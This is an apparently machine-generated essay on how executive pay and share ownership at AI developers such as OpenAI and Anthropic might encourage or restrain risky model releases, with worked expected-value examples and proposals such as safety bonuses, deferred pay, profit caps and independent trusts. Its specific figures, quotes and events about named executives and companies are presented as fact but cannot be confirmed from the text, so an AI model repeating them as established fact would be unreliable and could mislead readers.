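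Neither company stopped releasing models for long. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the delay. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that postponing the training would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. OpenAI said in November that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases, and Altman told Vanity Fair that the company was ready to grow revenue more slowly than it could, according to Dina. Outsiders can't check either statement without knowing how fast OpenAI would otherwise have released models and grown revenue.

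Anthropic seems to worry that wealth will change its staff. It has reportedly been asking job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI work for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy. Amodei has also reportedly voiced concern about keeping employees who are committed to the mission (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*).

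The interview question is a weak filter, because anyone who wants the job can guess the preferred answer. But the company's leaders presumably ask it because they think shares can affect people's judgement. The same concern applies to the founders, who own far more than any new employee will.

### Why two companies are too few

Both companies held something back in 2026, and that is weak evidence about shares. Suppose that if shares cause haste, OpenAI had an 80 percent chance of a costly delay that year and Anthropic a 40 percent chance. Suppose that if shares make no difference, each had a 60 percent chance. The probability of seeing both delays is then:

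shares cause haste: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32

shares make no difference: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

Someone who started out thinking the two theories were equally likely should now be 53 percent confident that shares make no difference. The percentages are invented, but less favorable ones would not change the result much.

The two companies also differ in several ways that could hide an effect of shares or look like one:

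- **Competition.** A company in front can afford to wait more easily than one that is behind. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, had just ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first when Anthropic announced its delay. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who testified for Musk, said that each company feels it has to be in the race, and agreed that the financial incentives would apply to Musk too if Tesla were developing AGI.
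- **Regulation.** Both companies signed the same voluntary commitments with the White House on 29 September 2026, the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Either may have become more careful because officials were watching.
- **Listing plans.** Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its shares began trading, when it already had the new investors' money. OpenAI has no daily share price to protect, and Altman had ruled out a listing in 2026.
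- **Beliefs about risk.** Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built a company around safety. People who think a catastrophe is likely will sometimes delay a model whether or not they own shares, so their caution could cancel out a real temptation to hurry.

Adding more companies to the comparison would be of limited help, because Musk, Zuckerberg and Pichai all own shares in theirs. Altman would still be the only chief executive without a direct stake, so anything unusual about OpenAI could be due to his lack of shares, his personality, the foundation that oversees the company, or the fact that it released ChatGPT first.

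Watching the same person before and after a change in equity would be more informative. If OpenAI gave Altman a large grant, outsiders could compare how often the company held back models in the years before and after it. If the grant came at the time of a stock market listing, though, they couldn't separate its effect from the effect of starting to report quarterly results to public shareholders.

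## Pay that would reward caution

An executive who always did what the shareholders wanted could still take risks that the public should refuse. Jensen and Meckling's remedy, giving managers shares, discourages managers from wasting the owners' money, but it doesn't address losses from an AI accident that fall on people who own no shares.

### Shareholders and everyone else

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is deciding whether to release a powerful model early. There is a 99 percent chance that this adds $50 billion to the company's value. There is a 1 percent chance that it destroys the company and costs outsiders $10 trillion. Shareholders can expect to gain:

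0.99 × $50 billion − 0.01 × $1 trillion = $39.5 billion

Society as a whole, including the shareholders, can expect to lose:

$39.5 billion − 0.01 × $10 trillion = −$60.5 billion

Giving the chief executive more shares doesn't change the answer. Someone who cares only about expected dollars should go ahead whether they own 1.4 percent of the company and expect to gain $553 million, or own 10 percent and expect to gain almost $4 billion.

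Shareholders gain on average as long as the chance of disaster is below about 4.8 percent, while society gains only if it is below about 0.45 percent. If the risk falls between those figures, a chief executive who serves the shareholders well will harm everyone else.

The example leaves out the benefits to users. If a successful release also gave outsiders benefits worth more than about $61 billion, perhaps through new medicines, society should want it to go ahead. Shareholders may even be too cautious about a product whose benefits go mostly to other people.

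Liability law is supposed to make companies take into account the harm they do to others. But a company worth $1 trillion can't pay $10 trillion in damages, and its shareholders don't owe the rest. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) describes how people who couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. Lawsuits work better against smaller harms that a court can trace to one company.

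Anthropic told investors that, as a public benefit corporation, it must also consider the people its conduct materially affects. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and in a listed company they need to own about $2 million of shares. The people at risk would therefore have to rely on investors to challenge decisions that increased the company's profits.

### Paying for what a board can measure

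Rewarding one part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use the example of paying teachers for their pupils' test scores. Teachers paid this way may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Critics preferred a fixed wage, and Holmstrom and Milgrom showed mathematically that it can be the best choice even when test scores are easy to measure.

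Imagine an executive with 10 units of attention to divide between the product and safety. Work on the product brings a reward of r per unit. Spending s units on safety is worth 4√s to the executive, in a clear conscience and a lower risk of disgrace. The square root means that each extra unit adds less than the one before, as it would if the first tests found the worst problems. The executive's total reward is:

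r × (10 − s) + 4√s

Another unit of safety work is worth about 2/√s, so the executive adds more until that falls to r:

2/√s = r, so s = 4/r²

When r is 1, the executive spends 4 units of time on safety. If the board doubles r to 2, that falls to 1. The executive cares about safety as much as before but now gives up more by spending time on it.

This is the best theoretical argument for Altman's flat salary, because removing a reward for product success leaves more attention for safety. But r covers every reward for product success, including fame. If fame alone is worth 2 per unit, an executive on a flat salary will spend 1 unit on safety, the same as an executive who gets no fame but whose shares are worth 2 per unit.

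A flat salary also works only for someone who already values safety. An executive who places no value on safety will give it no attention at any positive r. If independent tests let outsiders see good safety work and doubled its value to the executive, the best s would rise to 16/r², and even an executive with an r of 2 would spend 4 units on safety.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend dividing jobs so that one person does the work that is easy to measure and another does the rest, with strong incentives only for the first. An AI company could pay its head of sales by results and its head of safety a fixed salary. It can't divide the chief executive's job this way, because somebody has to decide whether a model is ready to sell.

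### What AI companies reward now

No leading AI developer has announced that its chief executive's pay depends on AI safety. Neither Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*, nor Gerut mentions a safety condition on the Amodeis' 2026 stock units.

Meta has moved further away from pay that would reward caution. It awarded executives, including chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth, stock options that depend on targets leading up to a company valuation of $9 trillion (Zillman, 2026, *Meta executives could earn nearly $1 billion each if they hit goals*). Stock options are the form of pay with the best evidence of encouraging financial risk.

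| Company | What executives' pay depends on | Announced link to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nothing known beyond Altman's small salary | None |
| Anthropic | Staying at the company and the stock market listing | None |
| Meta | A valuation of up to $9 trillion, for several executives | None |
| SpaceX | Market value, a colony on Mars and data centres in space, for Musk | None |
| Microsoft | Revenue, profit and share performance, with a small part for security | Security only |

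The SpaceX award is a useful precedent for tying pay to a goal that is distant, hard to reach and not financial. The company's board has made hundreds of billions of dollars depend partly on establishing a colony on another planet.

Most companies that tie executive pay to AI seem to want more AI. *AI in Incentive Plans*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a review of about 2,500 American companies' 2026 shareholder documents, which found that 58 had included AI in their executives' incentives. The same forum's *AI as a Performance Metric* reports that the clothing company Ralph Lauren planned to replace its bonus measures for citizenship and sustainability with measures of its progress on AI.

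### Bonuses for safety

In principle, a safety bonus can undo the damage that product incentives do, but only if the board can measure safety work. If the board in the example pays the executive q for each unit of that work, the best s becomes 4/(r − q)². With an r of 2 and a q of 1, safety work returns to 4 units.

Microsoft comes closest to trying this. Chinese hackers broke into American officials' Microsoft email accounts in 2023, and a government review blamed the company's poor security. Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025) says the company made security a separate part of its top executives' bonuses that year. Revenue and profit determined 70 percent of chief executive Satya Nadella's cash bonus, and security was one of three categories that determined the rest.

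Shares made up 83 percent of Nadella's target pay, and the cash bonus made up about 12 percent. If the three categories counted equally, security determined about 1.2 percent of the total, or a little over $1 million of his $96.4 million pay. Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'* that his pay fell to $90.6 million the following year, and that weaker Xbox revenue was one reason for his lower cash bonus.

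Nadella's 2024 pay at Microsoft shows how easily shares can outweigh a bonus. He asked the board to cut his cash bonus to reflect the security failures, and the board roughly halved it to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose 63 percent, to $79 million, because his stock awards were worth so much more.

A bigger bonus would make bad measurement more dangerous. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people. The company later told shareholders that 2010 had been the "best year in safety performance in our Company's history", and paid its executives part of their safety bonus. The bonus formula counted how often workers were hurt and how serious the incidents could have been. The year scored well on those measures because everyday injuries had become rarer. After a public outcry, the executives gave the safety bonuses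 to a fund for the victims' families.

An AI company could make the same mistake by rewarding the number of safety tests it runs or a fall in reported incidents. It could meet a testing target with easy tests, and the easiest way to reduce reported incidents is to discourage people from reporting them. These measures would also be a poor guide to the risk of a rare disaster.

Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita made a broader case against such bonuses in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022). They studied the hundred or so largest American companies and found that slightly more than half used environmental, social and governance (ESG) measures in their chief executives' pay. Most measures covered a narrow part of the welfare of a few groups, so executives might neglect whatever the company left out, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom had described.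 In nearly all cases, outsiders couldn't tell whether the bonus rewarded real improvement or was just extra pay.

That objection is strong when a friendly board scores the bonus in private, but weaker when an outside auditor chooses the tests and then scores and publishes the results. An auditor can still miss a new kind of danger, so the bonus would be most useful for known tasks, such as fixing a reported flaw by a deadline.

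### Making executives wait

A board can also make executives keep their shares for years, so they still own them when the consequences of a decision appear. Companies tend to cut investment when their chief executive's shares are about to vest, which suggests the timing of sales matters.

Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal looked for the opposite effect in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (2017). They compared companies where shareholder proposals for more long-term executive pay had narrowly passed with companies where they had narrowly failed. Chance largely decides such close votes, so the two groups should otherwise have been similar. The first group later became more profitable and invested more in research and in relations with employees and the public. This is good evidence that longer-term pay can benefit people other than shareholders, though none of those companies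 was deciding whether to risk a catastrophe.

Anthropic's restrictions on selling are short by comparison. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), current and former staff and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. About 1.6 billion shares can be sold within 76 days of the listing, and the rest over roughly a year. Companies use such restrictions mainly to stop heavy early selling from pushing down the share price. A rule meant to make founders careful would last more like ten years and still apply after they left.

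Waiting also keeps an executive's wealth at risk. Take someone with $20 billion of shares in the company from the first example and $280 million elsewhere, about what each Anthropic founder received at the listing. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, the early release changes expected satisfaction by:

0.99 × ln(21.28/20.28) + 0.01 × ln(0.28/20.28) ≈ +0.005

The executive would go ahead. With only $100 million elsewhere, the result is about −0.005, and the executive would refuse. The money taken out at the listing is just over 1 percent of this person's fortune, but it is enough to make gambling the rest acceptable.

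This restraint comes from the executive's fear of losing a fortune, so it works only if the disaster ruins the company. If a model harmed millions of people and the share price recovered, an executive could hold the shares for decades and lose nothing. Companies also compete for executives, who dislike waiting for their pay. Britain used to make its most senior bankers wait up to seven years for part of their bonuses, but in 2025 regulators shortened the period, partly to help British banks compete.

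A clawback lets a company take back pay it has already handed over. Since 2023, companies listed in America have had to recover bonuses based on incorrect financial results. A dangerous model wouldn't trigger that rule if the accounts were accurate. Microsoft's policy also covers misconduct, but an honest misjudgement about safety may not count as misconduct.

After Wells Fargo's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the bank's directors took back about $69 million from the former chief executive, John Stumpf, mostly by cancelling shares he had not yet received. They acted only after the scandal had become public. In a similar case, OpenAI's board would have almost nothing to take back from Altman.

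### Pay that behaves like debt

A lender gets the same repayment whether a company does well or brilliantly, but may lose everything if it fails. Executives can be in the same position if the company owes them a pension or other deferred pay, which economists call inside debt.

Bebchuk and Holger Spamann proposed something similar for banks in *Regulating Bankers' Pay* (2010). They wanted to tie bankers' pay to a mixture of the bank's shares, bonds and other securities instead of shares alone. Consider again the bank with $7 billion of its shareholders' money and $93 billion of debt that makes an even bet of $10 billion. An executive with 0.1 percent of the shares expects to gain $1.5 million from the bet. If the executive also holds 0.1 percent of the debt, that part of their pay expects to lose:

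0.5 × 0.001 × $3 billion = $1.5 million

The two cancel out, so the executive has no reason to make a bet that only moves money from lenders to shareholders.

Alex Edmans and Qi Liu explained in *Inside Debt* (2011) why owing an executive money can work better than offering a bonus for avoiding bankruptcy. An executive who is sure to lose the bonus no longer has a reason to be careful, but one who is owed money will recover more if the company keeps some of its value. Edmans and Liu found that executives should usually hold a larger fraction of the shares than of the debt, because shares motivate them to improve the company. The exception is when bankruptcy is likely or the executive's effort can save much of the company's value in a failure.

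The evidence mostly supports the idea. Chenyang Wei and David Yermack found in *Investor Reactions to CEOs' Inside Debt Incentives* (2011) that when American companies first had to disclose these pensions in detail, bond prices rose and share prices fell at companies whose chief executives had large ones. Investors evidently expected more caution. Sjoerd van Bekkum reported in *Inside Debt and Bank Risk* (2016) that banks whose chief executives had more inside debt in 2006 were less risky during the financial crisis. But cautious executives may prefer this kind of pay, so the pay may not have caused all of the caution.

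The prospect of losing bonuses didn't keep Credit Suisse out of trouble. The Swiss bank had paid part of its senior staff's bonuses in a form that would become worthless if the bank needed rescuing. When it did, in March 2023, staff lost about $400 million in bonuses.

Debt-like pay would have to be very large to restrain an AI founder. In the example of the early release, $1 billion of shares brings an expected gain of $39.5 million. The same executive would need to be owed $3.95 billion to expect an equal loss:

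0.01 × $3.95 billion = $39.5 million

An executive with $20 billion of shares would need $79 billion of pay that they would lose in a disaster to offset those shares. Altman has no shares to offset, so even $10 million of such pay would push him towards caution, but he might not notice that amount in a fortune of more than $3 billion.

Ordinary inside debt also protects only the company. A board could instead cancel the deferred pay if the company's model caused serious harm, whether or not the company survived. It could base the trigger on a 2025 California law, which defines a catastrophic risk from advanced AI partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The main drawback is that an executive with billions at stake would have a strong reason to hide an accident or blame someone else, so an outside body would have to decide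 what had happened.

Bebchuk and Spamann's mixture could be extended further, to the whole economy. Suppose an executive held $1 billion in a fund that owned every listed company in the world, together worth $150 trillion. If the whole $10 trillion loss fell on those companies, a disaster would cost the executive about $73 million, while a successful release would bring in only about $330,000. On average the executive would lose about $400,000 from the release, so the fund would give them a financial reason not to go ahead. But $400,000 is very little to someone with $1 billion, and the fund would still not reflect harm to people who own no shares.

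### Limiting the profit

OpenAI's old structure suggests another approach. A cap on profits limits what investors and employees can gain from a risky success while leaving them exposed to failure. In the early release example, suppose the company's value can rise by only x billion dollars before it reaches the cap. Shareholders would lose on average if:

0.99 × x < 0.01 × 1,000, so x < 10.1

They would therefore refuse only if the cap were within about $10 billion of the company's present value. A cap high enough to attract early investors will do little to restrain them for years.

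OpenAI's cap did not visibly calm its staff in November 2023, and the company removed it in 2025, as it was becoming more relevant. Altman told staff that capped profits had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong competitors. A cap that the company can remove once it starts to matter is weak protection, so a lasting one would probably have to be set by law or by a contract with someone outside the company.

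A founder could accept a personal cap without changing the company by signing a binding contract to give away everything above a fixed sum. If the sum were $1 billion, the early release would add nothing to what the founder keeps and would carry a 1 percent chance of losing the $1 billion.

### Giving up outside investments

For an executive without shares, the most useful change may be to restrict investments in other companies. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can get more effort on a task by rewarding it or by removing the rewards for whatever competes with it. They conclude that an employer should restrict outside activities most when it can't easily measure performance in the main job. It is very hard to measure how safely a chief executive runs an AI company, so a board that pays a flat salary has a particularly good reason to restrict the executive's outside investments.

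Disclosure is the mildest restriction, and it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they gave even higher figures, perhaps because the warning made them feel free to exaggerate. The people estimating allowed for some of the bias, but not enough. Directors have more time and expertise than these volunteers, and they can block a deal, so disclosure to them should work better than disclosure to the public.

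Selling the investments removes the conflict completely, and American officials often have to do it. When Henry Paulson left the bank Goldman Sachs to run the US Treasury in 2006, he sold about $500 million of its shares, and the law let him postpone the tax. If Altman sold his Helion stake at its June 2026 value of $4.1 billion, he could not postpone the tax and could owe nearly $900 million to the federal government. He might also struggle to find a buyer for almost a third of a company with no revenue, and a forced sale could damage Helion.

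OpenAI could ask for less. Altman could promise to give away any gain on his Helion stake above the June price, or OpenAI could refuse to buy from companies in which he owns more than, say, 5 percent. The second option would bar purchases from Helion but allow them from Stripe and Cerebras. However, it would protect OpenAI's finances more than the public's safety.

### Leaving the decision to someone else

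All the schemes so far are meant to improve the incentives of a person who gains from going ahead. A company can instead give the final decision to people who don't gain from it. At Anthropic, trustees with no financial interest in the company elect most of the company's board. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in 2025 that its safety committee could stop a release.

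Having no financial interest doesn't give people the knowledge or the will to act, and they may find it easier to agree with the experts who run the company. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic's trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Their influence also depends on which decisions reach them. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, found that under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether its risk assessments and release plans are good enough. The board and the trust must both approve when the company relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the danger from other companies' AI. In other cases, one of the two people making the final decision is an executive with $20 billion of shares.

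Outside investors can do little if the company ignores the trust. Sharma noted that they can sue to enforce its terms only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year. At $85 a share, that would take about $66 billion of stock, based on MarketWatch's count of 7.73 billion Class A shares. The trustees and the founders' company can also enforce the terms, but the founders are among the people the trust is supposed to restrain.

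Sharma proposes that boards decide before a crisis who can stop a release, how the company would pay for the delay, and what happens to managers who ignore the rules. Anyone who overrides a pause should have to record the reasons before the release. The finance chief would work out how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, promises to customers, cash and pay.

Anthropic could probably afford a delay. Mowshowitz calculated that it had $131 billion on hand, many times its quarterly revenue of about $17 billion, though it had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Many of its staff would be more immediately concerned with how the delay affected the value of their shares.

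A board can make sure that a safety delay doesn't cost employees their bonuses, though it can't protect them from a resulting fall in the share price. It could agree in advance to lower sales targets and extend deadlines whenever the safety committee stops a release. The committee, not the managers, would have to decide which delays qualified, because managers would have a reason to blame any late product on safety.
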